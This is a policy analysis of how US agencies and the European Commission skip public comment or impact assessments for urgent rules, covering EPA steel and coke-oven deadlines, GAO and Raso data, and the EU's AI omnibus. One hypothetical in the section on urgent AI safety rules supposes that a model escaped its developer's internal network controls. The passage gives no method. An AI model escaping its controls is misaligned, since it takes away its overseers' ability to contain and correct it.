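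In *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the new deadlines. EPA had found real faults in the 2024 rule. For example, it had set a limit on smoke from furnace pressure valves based on planned openings with at least two hours' warning, then applied that limit to openings with little or no warning. The findings mattered because in 2018 the same court had struck down a 20-month delay that EPA had justified only by saying it wanted more time to reconsider. The 2026 decision was unanimous, and President Biden had appointed two of the three judges, according to Courthouse News' *DC Circuit lets EPA delay stricter emission standards at steel mills*.

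The judges dismissed the good-cause claim as moot. They reasoned that even if EPA had wrongly skipped public comment in July 2025, it had since taken comments and adopted the same deadlines, so striking down the interim rule would achieve nothing. By then the original 2025 and 2026 dates had passed.

They also dismissed a challenge about monitoring chromium at the edge of each site. That duty begins a year after EPA publishes a test method, and EPA had not published one, so the old and new deadlines now had the same effect. An agency can postpone a duty without amending any rule by not finishing the technical work the duty depends on.

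In its interim rule on coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for blast furnaces, EPA said the 2024 deadlines were infeasible. Environmental groups sued, and in October EPA abandoned the rule because it no longer believed that the plants would face significant immediate difficulties. EPA told the court that the ovens could fully comply, according to *EPA Reverses Course on Toxic Emissions from Steel Industry Coke Ovens*, published by Earthjustice, whose lawyers opposed the delay.

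Then, on 21 November, President Trump exempted all the coke plants for two years. He used a clause of the Clean Air Act that allows an exemption when the necessary technology is unavailable and national security requires it. No president had used the clause before 2025. He said the 2024 timetable put the plants in an "impossible position". Two weeks later, the Federal Register published EPA's notice withdrawing the interim rule. The notice included EPA's finding that the plants could comply.

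Environmental groups are challenging the exemption, and the government argues that courts essentially cannot review it. The exemption was still in force in June 2026, when Hart-Curran and Kranz suggested that ordinary notice and comment might have produced a single, reasoned answer about feasibility. EPA might well have reached a better answer that way, but the president could still have used his separate power to reject it.

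### Why a ruling comes too late

A late court ruling can remedy less of the harm from a postponement than from most other amendments. If a court strikes down a repeal after a year, the public has lost one year of protection but gets the rest back. A one-year postponement would already have had its full effect by then, and the court could not undo the resulting pollution.

An agency can also replace an interim rule with a final one before a court rules on the interim rule. EPA replaced its methane and steel interim rules within about five months, but the court ruling on steel came a year after the interim rule. Judges seldom find clear enough grounds to suspend a rule early. Unless they do, an agency that moves this quickly may never have to defend its claim of urgency.

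The courts' decisions can reasonably be defended. The normal remedy for skipping comment is to make the agency take comments, and EPA had already done that. Repeating the process would have taken more time and probably produced the same deadlines. The judges in the steel case also examined the deadlines, so the mills did not get their extension on EPA's word alone. But if an agency only has to take comments later, it loses as little by falsely claiming urgency as the Energy Department did by issuing a direct final rule and then withdrawing it.

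### Can later comment cure the missing notice?

The judges in the steel case relied partly on *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania*, a 2020 Supreme Court decision. In 2017 federal departments had used interim final rules to let more employers with religious or moral objections leave contraception out of their staff's health insurance. The departments took comments afterwards and issued final rules in 2018. Pennsylvania and New Jersey argued that the final rules were invalid too, because the departments had made up their minds before hearing from anyone.

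The Supreme Court disagreed. The interim rules contained everything a proposal must contain and asked for comments, so the departments had met the notice requirements for the final rules. The Court refused to add a test of whether officials had kept an open mind. It also saw no need to decide whether the departments had good cause in 2017, so the decision validates the final rules but leaves open whether the interim rules were lawful while they lasted. When a rule makes only a short postponement, though, most of its effect may fall in the interim period.

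The day after the decision, the law professor Kristin Hickman published a post asking whether it had "just gut[ted]" the Act's rulemaking procedures. She and Mark Thomson had proposed nearly the opposite approach in 2016. As Seidenfeld summarises their proposal, courts should presume that a rule is invalid if the agency took comments only after issuing it, though the agency could try to rebut the presumption. This would give agencies a strong reason to take comments first. It would also put sound rules, possibly including the steel deadlines, at risk because they were issued before comments were taken. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with *Little Sisters*.

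Seidenfeld wants courts to accept interim final rules more readily. He argues that rulemaking has become so slow that the public can lose more by waiting for a good rule than by commenting on it late. He would require the agency to have evidence that the interim rule is objectively better than the existing one, and a different set of values would not be enough. He also worries that interim rules will become permanent and that agencies will grow attached to what they have already adopted.

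Seidenfeld's conditions distinguish fairly well among the 2025 cases. The data problems at the steel mills might satisfy them, but a new administration's preference for lighter regulation would not. The coke-oven rule would fail because EPA abandoned its evidence within about three months. But someone has to enforce the conditions, and mootness kept judges from considering good cause in both the methane and steel cases. Seidenfeld's argument is also stronger for a rule that delivers benefits sooner than for a postponement, which delays benefits that an agency has already found worthwhile after a full round of comments.

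### Lin's case for moving faster

The strongest evidence that agencies can be trusted with urgent powers comes from *Preliminary Injunctive Regulation* (2016), by Albert Lin, a law professor at the University of California, Davis. Lin examined 874 occasions between 1994 and 2014 on which EPA claimed good cause. In 484 of them, EPA made housekeeping changes or technical corrections, such as fixing typing errors or updating reference numbers. In most of the rest, it corrected earlier rules or carried out decisions it had no power to change. Only 16 of the rules had significant substantive effects. Lin concludes that EPA has used the exception too little, particularly for new technologies.

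Lin's argument starts with the length of a typical EPA rulemaking, which is five or six years. During that time a new technology can acquire users, investors and lobbyists, which makes it politically harder to regulate even if it proves dangerous. Lin wants agencies to act more like a judge who grants a preliminary injunction, an order that holds things steady until a full hearing. They would weigh how long the ordinary procedure would take, what harm the delay could do, and what burden a quick rule would place on others. After issuing the quick rule, they would take comments and write a permanent one.

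Lin's main example is the fracking boom on the Fort Berthold reservation in North Dakota, where more than 1,000 wells were releasing harmful vapours. EPA had made temporary agreements with the operators and planned to replace them with individual permits, but it could not process hundreds of applications before the agreements expired. It had to choose between disrupting the wells and letting emissions resume unchecked. In August 2012 it issued an interim rule that restricted the emissions and protected people while EPA gathered their comments. Seven months later it revised the restrictions in response to those comments.

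The 2025 cases expose a weakness in the study. Lin classified 69 timing changes, including postponed compliance dates, as rules that did not change the substance of the law, and the methane and steel postponements would have fallen into that category. He did note that eight cases in which a new administration delayed its predecessor's rules, including stricter limits on arsenic in drinking water, looked politically motivated. Even if all 69 had been significant, such rules would still make up less than a tenth of the total, so his finding that EPA showed restraint holds for those two decades.

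Lin found that when EPA did make substantive changes in a hurry, it usually let existing practices continue or delayed new requirements. EPA was therefore not mainly using urgency to protect people sooner. It imposed new duties in only a handful of cases, as in 1999, when it banned certain refrigerants because of new evidence that they were toxic.

### Tightening and loosening

The statute uses the same words for urgent rules that add a duty and urgent rules that remove one. This is a sensible starting point, because urgently loosening a rule can also protect people. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, EPA and the Coast Guard suspended some response requirements for other oil facilities and vessels to help with the cleanup. EPA has also quickly authorised supplies of ozone-depleting chemicals so that patients would not run out of inhalers. A company facing penalties for failing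 to do something impossible also has a fair claim to quick relief.

Wrongly tightening a rule can also do serious harm. It can force a company to shut down a useful service, and a small competitor may not survive until the agency corrects the rule. Regulators who move fast on safety will probably get some rules wrong.

Still, there are two reasons to demand more proof when an agency urgently loosens a rule. First, a mistaken exemption can lead to injuries that no later rule can undo, while the harm from a mistaken duty is often financial. Second, a deadline is public from the day the agency sets it, whereas an accident comes without warning, so the agency can usually propose a change months ahead if companies cannot meet the deadline. It should have to explain what it learned too late to do so, and why it could not help only the companies that were struggling. EPA might have met that standard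 for some of the steel requirements, but it would have had little chance of meeting it for the coke-oven rule.

### What an urgent AI safety rule might be

An AI counterpart to the air-safety rule would begin with an incident. Suppose a developer reports that its model escaped the controls on its internal network, and investigators find that other developers rely on the same faulty controls. A regulator could order all of them to test for the fault within a week and restrict the affected models until they fixed it. The danger would be specific and recent, and the faulty controls would stay in use if the regulator waited for comments first. Developers could comment on the tests while carrying them out.

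A rule based only on the general speed of AI progress would be much harder to defend, since it would not identify a particular harm. Lin's approach would give more weight to the risk that a technology becomes entrenched, but he would still want the agency to show why the ordinary procedure would be inadequate.

Announcing a rule can itself cause harm. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, judges let an agency change price controls without notice because sellers could have raised prices or held back oil before the change. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument about pipeline construction, since companies plan such projects long in advance and the agency had no evidence that companies could speed them up. A large training run is more like building a pipeline than changing a price, because a developer needs time to assemble the chips and data. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers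 that let anyone run it, takes much less time and cannot be reversed. An agency would therefore have a better case for skipping notice when it restricts the release of weights than when it restricts training.

A regulator can also have a legitimate reason to loosen a rule urgently. If a developer had to publish a risk assessment describing a weakness that attackers could still exploit, the regulator might suspend the requirement to publish that passage until the developer fixed the weakness, while still requiring the developer to submit the full report privately. Postponing the whole publication duty because developers were not ready would be much harder to justify, since they would have known the deadline all along.

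The length of a delay would matter more for frontier AI than for a steel mill, which runs the same furnaces for years. EPA gave oil and gas companies an 18-month delay. If California's duty to publish a risk summary with each new frontier model were postponed for as long, every model released in that time would be exempt. A later ruling could restore the duty for the next model, but people would already be using the earlier ones without having seen their risk summaries.

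## How often agencies skip public comment, and why

Several researchers have counted rules across the whole federal government and found that agencies skip public comment on roughly half of them, often for routine reasons. These counts are a better guide to how agencies normally use fast tracks than court cases are, because routine changes such as correcting a misprint don't lead to lawsuits. There is also some evidence that agencies skip comment more readily when a lawsuit is unlikely.

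### About half of all rules

In 1998 GAO sampled 250 of the 4,658 final actions agencies had published in the Federal Register in 1997 and checked whether each had begun as a proposal. About 51 percent had not, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. Most of these were routine. For example, the Coast Guard set up a safety zone for a fireworks display on the Columbia River, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allotted a radio channel to Belview, Minnesota.

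Agencies had classed about a fifth of the actions without a proposal as substantive or significant, and 11 of the year's 61 major rules had no proposal. Agencies cited good cause for about 59 percent of the actions without a proposal. For most of the others, they used exemptions covering whole categories, such as military or personnel matters. They usually explained good cause clearly, but sometimes said little more than that a proposal would delay a rule that was in the public interest. Agencies presumably think all their rules are in the public interest, so this argument would justify skipping the proposal for almost any rule.

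Later studies produced similar figures. In 2012 GAO reported that between 2003 and 2010 agencies published no proposal for about 44 percent of some 30,000 non-major rules and 35 percent of 568 major ones. Raso's *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures* (2015) found that agencies issued 52 percent of all rules and 37 percent of major rules without a proposal between 1995 and 2012.

It is harder to say whether agencies are skipping public comment more often. A study of six months in 1987 put the share of rules issued this way at about a third, but GAO warned that the researchers used different methods. Direct final rules became more common after a White House review encouraged them in 1993. GAO found 47 in 1992 and 365 in 1997, though its search may also have counted notices confirming earlier rules. The number of interim final rules stayed at about 400 a year.

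*Access Denied* (Minovi and Choiniere, 2025) counted 182 rules issued without notice and comment in the first six months of the second Trump administration, about 30 percent of the roughly 600 final rules at six science agencies. It was written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that accuses the administration of attacking health and safety rules. The 30 percent figure is lower than the government-wide rate in earlier decades, but it doesn't show that the six agencies were unusually careful, because rates differ widely between agencies and a count gives a corrected misprint the same weight as a repeal. Someone would have to compare the same agencies' rates in earlier years to show a change in behaviour, and examine the 182 rules to show misuse.

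### Major rules from 2013 to January 2025

GAO's 2026 report examined the largest rules, known as major rules. Agencies issued 1,177 of them between 20 January 2013 and 20 January 2025. GAO found that agencies issued 128 of these without a proposal, labelling them interim final or direct final.

Only 12 of the 128 rules were direct final rules. Eleven of those were Energy Department conservation standards, issued under a statute with its own direct final procedure, so they provide little evidence of how agencies use the "unnecessary" exception. The other 116 were interim final rules, and agencies cited good cause for 82 of them, often on more than one ground.

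| Ground for good cause | Interim final rules citing it, out of 82 |
|---|---|
| Contrary to the public interest | 75 |
| Impracticable | 53 |
| Unnecessary | 13 |

Agencies therefore justified most of these rules as urgent and few as technical, as one would expect of rules with large economic effects. For the remaining 34 rules, agencies relied on another exemption or statute in 29 cases and gave no reason in five.

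Agencies issued 55 of the 116 interim rules in response to COVID-19, including 30 from the Small Business Administration on emergency payroll loans, which Congress had told it to issue without notice and comment. Agencies fast-tracked between three and ten major rules a year from 2013 to 2019, then 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. This suggests that agencies did not routinely claim urgency for their largest rules in normal times.

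Agencies that skipped public comment usually still did economic analysis. They published information on costs and benefits for 38 of the 41 interim rules they issued before the pandemic, but for only 18 of the 55 pandemic rules.

The 128 rules make up about 11 percent of all major rules, compared with 35 percent in GAO's previous report. The drop may not be a real improvement, because the earlier figure covered any major rule without a proposal, while the new one came from a search for rules that agencies had labeled interim final or direct final. That search could have missed a rule published as "final" with no proposal, as the Energy Department's shower-head repeal was in 2025.

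Agencies did become more likely to ask for comments after issuing a rule. They invited them on 115 of the 116 interim rules, compared with 63 percent of the major rules without proposals in the 2012 report. The number of comments ranged from one to more than 120,000. But agencies never issued a final version of 64 of the 116 rules (55 percent), and the final version is where they would normally answer the comments. Some of the 64 may have been short-lived pandemic measures that didn't need one. For 49 of the 52 rules that did get a final version, agencies documented that they had considered the comments.

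Agencies may leave comments unanswered even when a rule matters to many people. According to The Regulatory Review's *GAO Calls on Agencies to Respond to All Comments*, the Department of Health and Human Services received 4,627 comments on a rule defining "pre-existing condition" for health insurance and never officially responded to any of them.

### The threat of a lawsuit

Raso, a lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission with a doctorate in political science, wanted to know why agencies use exemptions as often as they do. Raso calls any use of an exemption "avoidance," whether or not the agency was entitled to it, so the fireworks rule and an unlawful repeal would both count.

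Raso assumes that agency leaders want to save staff time and keep control of their policies. Public comment threatens both, because officials have to read the criticism and either answer it or change the rule. They will therefore use an exemption unless someone is likely to punish them. Congress and the White House seldom check whether an agency has followed the procedure unless they dislike the rule itself, so enforcement falls mostly to the courts. Between 1983 and 2008, agencies subject to White House review used notice and comment for about 52 percent of their rules, compared with 49 percent for agencies exempt from that review.

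To test this, Raso compared notice and comment with two duties to study a rule's effects. One is the small-business study under the Regulatory Flexibility Act. The other is the written statement that the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act requires when a rule would force companies, or state, local and tribal governments, to spend more than about $100 million a year. Using the same set of rules for all three helps exclude other explanations, such as Congress watching some rules more closely than others.

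| | Notice and comment | Small-business study | Unfunded-mandates statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all rules that skipped it | 52% | Over 92% | Over 99% |
| Share of major rules that skipped it | 37% | 62% | 78% |
| Court cases about skipping it | 156 | 72 | 4 |
| Cases the agency won | 105 | 61 | 4 |
| What a court can do | Strike down the rule | Strike down the rule, though judges left it standing in 5 of 11 losses | Order the agency to write the statement, with the rule still in force |

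The pattern fits Raso's theory, but it is weaker than the figures for all rules suggest. Both Acts apply only to rules with effects above a certain size, and most rules are far too small. The row for major rules is a fairer test, and it shows the same order with narrower gaps. Even among major rules, some exemptions are probably correct, since a rule can be major because it pays out government money, without requiring anyone else to spend any.

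Raso also found that the FCC skipped notice and comment on 15 percent of its rules, EPA on 45 percent, the Department of Homeland Security on 72 percent, and the State Department on 77 percent. The FCC and EPA issue only 9 percent of federal rules, but they issued two-thirds of the rules in a separate sample of 282 that were challenged in court. The agencies that are sued most thus appear to be more careful to follow the procedure. But Raso calls this comparison "merely suggestive", and the State Department can often rely on the foreign affairs exemption, regardless of any fear of lawsuits.

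### Putting numbers on the risk

Raso expresses the threat as a product of three terms:

**litigation risk = chance of a suit × chance of losing it × cost of losing**

The chance of a suit depends on who is allowed to sue, how long they have, and whether any of them can afford to. The chance of losing depends on how clearly the law limits the exemption. The limits of good cause are very unclear, and Raso lists eleven considerations that courts have weighed in deciding whether an agency had it. The consequences of losing depend on the remedy. They are worst for the agency when a court strikes down the whole rule, and mildest when the court leaves the rule in force while the agency repairs the procedure.

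Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency can save nine months by skipping comment. It estimates a 20 percent chance that someone will sue and a 50 percent chance that it would then lose and have to start again, which would add 12 months. The expected delay is 0.2 × 0.5 × 12, or 1.2 months, so skipping comment saves 7.8 months on average. Even if a suit were certain, the expected delay would be only six months. Skipping comment would stop saving time on average only if the chance of being sued and losing reached 75 percent.

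The odds of a suit seem to be much lower than 20 percent for an ordinary rule. In Raso's data, agencies skipped notice and comment on nearly 14,000 rules and courts considered 156 challenges, or about one for every 89 rules. That average includes thousands of rules nobody would contest, so a controversial repeal would be far more likely to end in court. The number of cases may also understate how much the threat of a suit deters agencies from skipping comment, if they already use notice and comment for the rules they expect people to challenge.

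Besides causing delay, losing in court can undo enforcement that relied on the rule. Some officials will also follow the procedure simply because they find comments useful. But when an agency is only postponing a requirement temporarily, losing can have almost no consequences, as happened with EPA's methane deadlines. An agency is also less likely to be sued over an amendment that helps every company that could afford to sue.

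### When Congress added scrutiny

A 1996 change in the law provides a better test than comparing agencies. Until then, courts could not review an agency's claim that a rule needed no small-business study. Congress gave small businesses and other small entities the right to challenge these claims. The share of rules that skipped the study fell to 78 percent the following year, then moved back towards its average of 92 percent. Agencies won most of the cases, and the number of cases fell from about seven a year to about two. Raso suggests that people may have sued less often because they saw little to gain. If so, agencies skipped the study less often only while they took the risk of a lawsuit seriously.

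The same law added a step for only two agencies, EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). When either planned a rule that would significantly affect many small businesses, it had to convene a review panel and consult some of those businesses, which usually took about 60 days. Each agency still decided for itself whether a rule would have that effect.

EPA and OSHA prepared small-business studies for 19 percent of their rules before the change and 12 percent afterwards. The figure for all other agencies stayed at 14 percent. Raso infers that the two agencies declared more of their rules insignificant to escape the panels.

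Another possible explanation is that the two agencies wrote fewer rules that hurt small businesses because the Congress that created the panels was hostile to them. Raso concedes that the data cannot exclude this. The drop also did not immediately follow the change in the law. The two agencies prepared studies for 29 percent of their rules in 1997 and fell below 10 percent only from 1998. Agencies may have started many of the 1997 rules before the law changed, which could explain the delay.

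If Raso is right, safeguards for AI rules could backfire. Suppose lawmakers required an independent safety study for every "substantive" amendment to frontier AI obligations and left the regulator to decide which amendments were substantive. Each study would take time and might produce awkward findings, so the regulator would have a new reason to call an amendment technical. Fewer amendments could then receive serious scrutiny.

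### Rules missing from the public agenda

Raso took most of the data from the Unified Agenda, a list of planned rules that the government is supposed to publish twice a year. The list is incomplete. Nou and Stiglitz (2016), in *Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure*, collected 65,833 proposed rules that agencies had published in the Federal Register between 1983 and 2014, and found that agencies had put only about 28 percent of them on the Agenda beforehand, or about 31 percent counting entries added later.

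Raso's data must leave out many rules, because they contain fewer than 27,000 for 1995 to 2012, while GAO counted more than 30,000 in just eight of those years. Many of the missing rules are minor, such as orders to replace a part in one type of aircraft. The data cover larger rules better. About 70 percent of significant proposals and 75 percent of those with the largest economic effects appear in advance.

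The finding that agencies skip comment on about half of their rules holds despite this problem, because GAO drew its 1998 sample from the Federal Register and got nearly the same figure. GAO's 2012 data also confirm that agencies rarely prepare the other two studies. The comparison between agencies and the test of the 1996 law depend more on the Agenda, so they are less reliable.

Nou and Stiglitz found that agencies list a smaller share of their proposed rules on the Agenda when the president's opponents control at least one house of Congress. The share falls by about 4 percentage points for all proposed rules and 7 points for longer ones. Agencies under the president's direct control account for most of the drop. Agencies may leave some rules off for innocent reasons, such as a sudden emergency or poor coordination, but disorganisation alone would not explain this pattern, so some of the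 omissions are probably deliberate. Raso's theory would predict poor compliance here too, since nobody can sue an agency for leaving a rule off the Agenda.

Agencies have left some important rules off the Agenda. EPA, for example, did not list its 2009 proposal to find that greenhouse gases endanger public health. People could still comment on that proposal after it appeared. Nou and Stiglitz did not study rules issued without a proposal, for which an Agenda entry might be the only advance warning.

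### Small amendments and lost protection

GAO's 2026 report covers only major rules, and an amendment to frontier AI obligations could easily be too small to count as one. If a federal agency administered such obligations and raised their compute threshold, ten developers might each save $2 million a year. The total, $20 million, would be a fifth of the $100 million that usually makes a rule major. The added risk to the public could be much larger than the saving, but it would be harder to estimate, and the agency might leave it out of the calculation.

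GAO's older reports and Raso's study include small rules, but they record which exemption the agency used, not whether the rule tightened or loosened a protection. GAO also did not judge, in its 1998 or 2026 report, whether any agency was entitled to its exemption. These figures therefore can't show how many of the skipped comment periods were improper. Lin examined what each rule changed, but only at EPA.

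None of these studies measured whether people were less safe because an agency had skipped comment. To find out, a researcher would have to identify rules that loosened a protection, compare those that went through notice and comment with those that did not, and track injuries or pollution afterwards. The comparison would be difficult because agencies choose which rules to exempt, and those rules may differ in other ways that affect safety. The best evidence that comments improve rules is indirect, such as the Brookings finding that EPA often accepted knowledgeable comments.

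Measuring the effect would be even harder for frontier AI. The disasters these obligations are meant to prevent are rare, so a regulator could weaken a duty to assess catastrophic risk and see no accident for years, even if the amendment had removed a safeguard that developers would later need.

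## Changes called simplification: the European Union's omnibus laws and the AI Act

The European Commission can skip work that normally comes before a proposed law, including the public consultation and the impact assessment. It has done so for several omnibus proposals, which amend a number of laws at once in the name of simplification. Parliament and the Council must still approve the text, whereas a US agency using a fast track can make a rule binding before anyone affected has commented on it. The Commission has proposed twelve omnibus packages since February 2025, according to *Simpler rules, faster?* (2026), an account of a debate held by SEAP, an association of Brussels lobbyists. One of those packages led to the law that changed the AI Act in July 2026.

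### How urgency removes two steps at once

The Commission prepares laws under its Better Regulation rules, which consist of guidelines and a longer "toolbox" of instructions for officials. According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025), officials must prepare an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects and the Commission has more than one option. Any proposal that needs an impact assessment also needs an online public consultation of at least 12 weeks.

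The rules allow exceptions "for good reasons", including "political urgency", which they do not define. The commissioner responsible for Better Regulation, who is currently also the commissioner for simplification, decides whether to grant an exception. A proposal exempted from the impact assessment no longer needs a public consultation either. Instead of the assessment, the Commission publishes an "analytical document" with its evidence and cost estimates, up to three months after it adopts the proposal. When the Ombudsman investigated, the rules did not specify what this document had to contain.

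The Commission argues that the Better Regulation rules are working methods that do not legally bind it. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions but cannot overturn their decisions, accepted that the rules leave room for discretion. But the EU's courts have held that an authority that publishes internal rules must give proper reasons for departing from them. The Commission can therefore skip an impact assessment if it properly explains why.

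### The Ombudsman's three cases

Civil society organisations complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, about three sets of proposals that the Commission had called urgent. The first, part of the Omnibus I package, reduced companies' duties to check their supply chains for environmental damage and human rights abuses. The second relaxed some environmental conditions for farmers, and the third strengthened EU law against migrant smuggling. All three would normally have needed an impact assessment, but none had one.

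| | Company sustainability | Farm policy | Migrant smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of proposal | 26 February 2025 | 15 March 2024 | 28 November 2023 |
| Commission's case for urgency | Weak competitiveness, and duties about to begin | Farmers' protests, some of them violent | Rising migration and the needs of Europol, the EU's police agency |
| Record of the decision to skip the assessment | An email that gave no reason | None | None |
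| Analytical document | No finding of delay | More than nine months after the proposal | Four and a half and five and a half months after the proposals |
| Progress by November 2025 | Parliament and Council had each adopted a position | Law since May 2024 | Not yet law |

The Commission's claim of urgency was strongest in the farm case. Protests had spread across the EU, and officials feared that they would escalate. Parliament and the Council passed the law in 59 days without substantial changes, which the Commission cited as proof that speed was necessary. But the analytical document appeared seven months after the law had passed, so nobody could use it in deciding how to vote. Urgency also doesn't explain why the Commission consulted the four main farming organisations but not environmental groups. The Commission said that it already knew the environmental groups' position and wanted to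 hear from those "directly concerned", but the Ombudsman pointed out that it could have heard from both in the same time.

In the sustainability case, the Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours to comment on the draft, from a Friday evening to a Saturday evening. The normal minimum is ten working days, or 48 hours for an urgent proposal, though the Commission's secretariat can shorten the deadline further. The Commission replied that it had held an extra meeting that Saturday morning and that every department had commented in time. The Ombudsman doubted that all of them could have contributed meaningfully. Outsiders had attended a two-day "reality check" and workshop that month, but most of those invited represented industry, and the Commission could not explain how it had chosen them.

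The Commission argued that companies would soon have to start complying and needed relief before then. That was a better reason to postpone the deadlines quickly than to skip the assessment of permanent cuts to the duties. Parliament and the Council postponed the deadlines in a separate law in April 2025, less than two months after the Commission proposed it, but were still negotiating the cuts in November. The Ombudsman also distinguished an emergency from a "priority", the word the Commission's website used for simplification.

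The smuggling proposals had not become law two years after the Commission presented them as too urgent to assess. The Commission couldn't have known how long the negotiations would take, but a 12-week consultation would have made little difference to the result. For one of the two proposals, it had published no reason for skipping the assessment.

On 25 November 2025 the Ombudsman found that these failings, taken together, amounted to maladministration. She wrote that the Commission interpreted urgency so broadly that any situation could count as urgent if its political leaders decided so. She recommended that the Commission define urgency, record who asked for each exemption and why, explain it publicly, and set minimum standards for evidence and consultation when it has to move fast.

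### Has the Commission changed the rules?

The European Commission replied in February 2026 and set out a new policy on 28 April in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). The Commission now describes urgency as a need for swift action to prevent significant harm, meet a legal obligation or "seize a critical opportunity". To judge whether a proposal is urgent, it will consider possible crises, the consequences of waiting, legal deadlines, and "political context creating a need for urgent action".

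An urgent proposal with significant effects should now have an impact assessment where feasible. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, should review that assessment. The Commission will also normally invite evidence from the public. In exceptional cases, the commissioner for Better Regulation can still waive these steps, but the Commission must record the exemption and explain it in the proposal. The analytical document must at least define the problem, describe the chosen approach and assess the main effects.

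These are improvements on an unexplained email, but when the European Ombudsman closed the cases on 23 June 2026, she was not convinced that they would be enough. In her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), she called "political context" too vague and warned that urgent law-making could become the norm. She also noted that the promise to keep records seemed to cover only requests from departments. In her three cases, the instruction to skip the assessment had come from above the departments.

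Two further weaknesses matter for safety rules. In an early call for evidence, people can describe a problem but don't yet know what the Commission will propose, so they may have no chance to object to the option it chooses. The Commission also kept the three-month limit for publishing the analytical document. In the farm case, it could have met that limit and still published its evidence a month after the law passed.

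Under the new policy, the Commission will also distinguish major initiatives from "targeted" ones, which improve a law's effectiveness or efficiency without significantly altering its policy objectives. The scrutiny board can give a major proposal a negative opinion, but it will only recommend improvements to a targeted one. This could increase scrutiny overall, because the Commission wants to assess some targeted proposals that previously had no assessment. But whether an amendment alters a law's objectives is a poor test of how much it changes the law. Parliament and the Council could halve every fine in a safety law without changing its objective of protecting the public.

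The Commission says that its new approach to urgent proposals took effect immediately, but it has to rewrite its guidelines and toolbox to put the approach fully into practice. It had apparently not finished doing so by October 2026. In August, its *Better regulation* page still listed the guidelines of November 2021 and a toolbox dated December 2025, both of which predate the new policy. In October, *By invitation only*, from the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, still called the revision "ongoing" (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026).

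More than 60 civil society organisations, trade unions and academics wrote to the Commission in June to warn that the overhaul would make assessments and consultations easier to skip, according to The Good Lobby's *The Commission's response to our demand* (2026). The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society in EU law-making, supports simpler rules but wants stronger evidence and more democratic scrutiny, according to its *Better regulation does not mean deregulation* (2026).

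### The AI omnibus, from proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, six days before the Ombudsman's finding. It published no impact assessment and relied on a staff working document and several earlier consultations, including a four-week call for evidence that ended in mid-October and covered its whole digital simplification package. At that stage, people could say what they disliked about the AI Act, but they had no draft amendments to comment on.

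An impact assessment could have compared other ways to reach the same goal. For example, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies loosening the duty to train staff on the grounds that the duty burdened smaller companies in particular, yet the final law loosens it for companies of every size. An impact assessment would normally have examined whether exempting only small companies would be enough.

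Other bodies examined the proposal after its publication. The EU's data protection authorities gave a joint opinion in January 2026, and the European Economic and Social Committee followed in March. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed about AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They later reached an agreement, which Parliament approved on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

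The two institutions signed the law on 8 July, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. EU regulations normally take effect 20 days after publication, but this one took effect after three, on 27 July, "as a matter of urgency", because the AI Act's main duties on high-risk systems would otherwise have begun on 2 August.

That deadline put pressure on the whole negotiation, although only some of the amendments depended on it. Parliament and the Council had to move the high-risk dates by 2 August or let the duties begin, but they had no such deadline for changing the duty to train staff or the treatment of machinery. Because the Commission put everything in one proposal, legislators could not easily take more time over the permanent changes without risking the postponement. A short separate law could have moved the dates, as with the sustainability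 package.

### Sorting the amendments

In the final law, Parliament and the Council describe the amendments as making compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection". The main provisions differ too much for one description to fit them all.

| Provision | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Final law | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | Postponement |
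| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the same decision, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | Postponement |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Existing systems get until 2 February 2027 | Existing systems get until 2 December 2026 | Postponement |
| AI literacy of staff | Companies must take measures to ensure a sufficient level, as far as they can | Governments encourage companies to do so | Companies must take measures to support it, with no guaranteed level | Narrower duty |
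| Registration of systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Required | Abolished | Required, with less information | Mainly simplification |
| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | No such change | Equivalent duties to come under machinery law | Depends on rules still to come |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No such change | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Stricter duty |

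Some less prominent amendments are simplification in the ordinary sense. An organisation that wants to certify AI systems under several EU laws can apply once and be assessed once. A public body that has already studied a system's effects on privacy can refer to that study in its wider assessment of fundamental rights. Both amendments reduce duplicate paperwork but keep the work that protects people.

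The AI Act treats systems used in certain sensitive areas as high-risk, but a provider can decide that its own system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt. The provider must then list the system in a public EU database, so outsiders can find and question doubtful exemptions. The Commission proposed abolishing this duty as a simplification, which would have removed the check. Parliament and the Council kept the duty but shortened the entry. Whether this weakens the check will depend on which details providers no longer have to give.

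The literacy amendment narrows a duty. Suppose a hospital runs one short course on a diagnostic tool and finds that many of its staff still misread the results. Under the old wording, a regulator could ask whether the hospital had done what it reasonably could to bring them to a sufficient level of AI literacy. The hospital can now argue that the course supported their learning and that the law requires no particular result. The old duty had applied since February 2025, so the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is mistaken in stating that the law rolled back nothing already in force.

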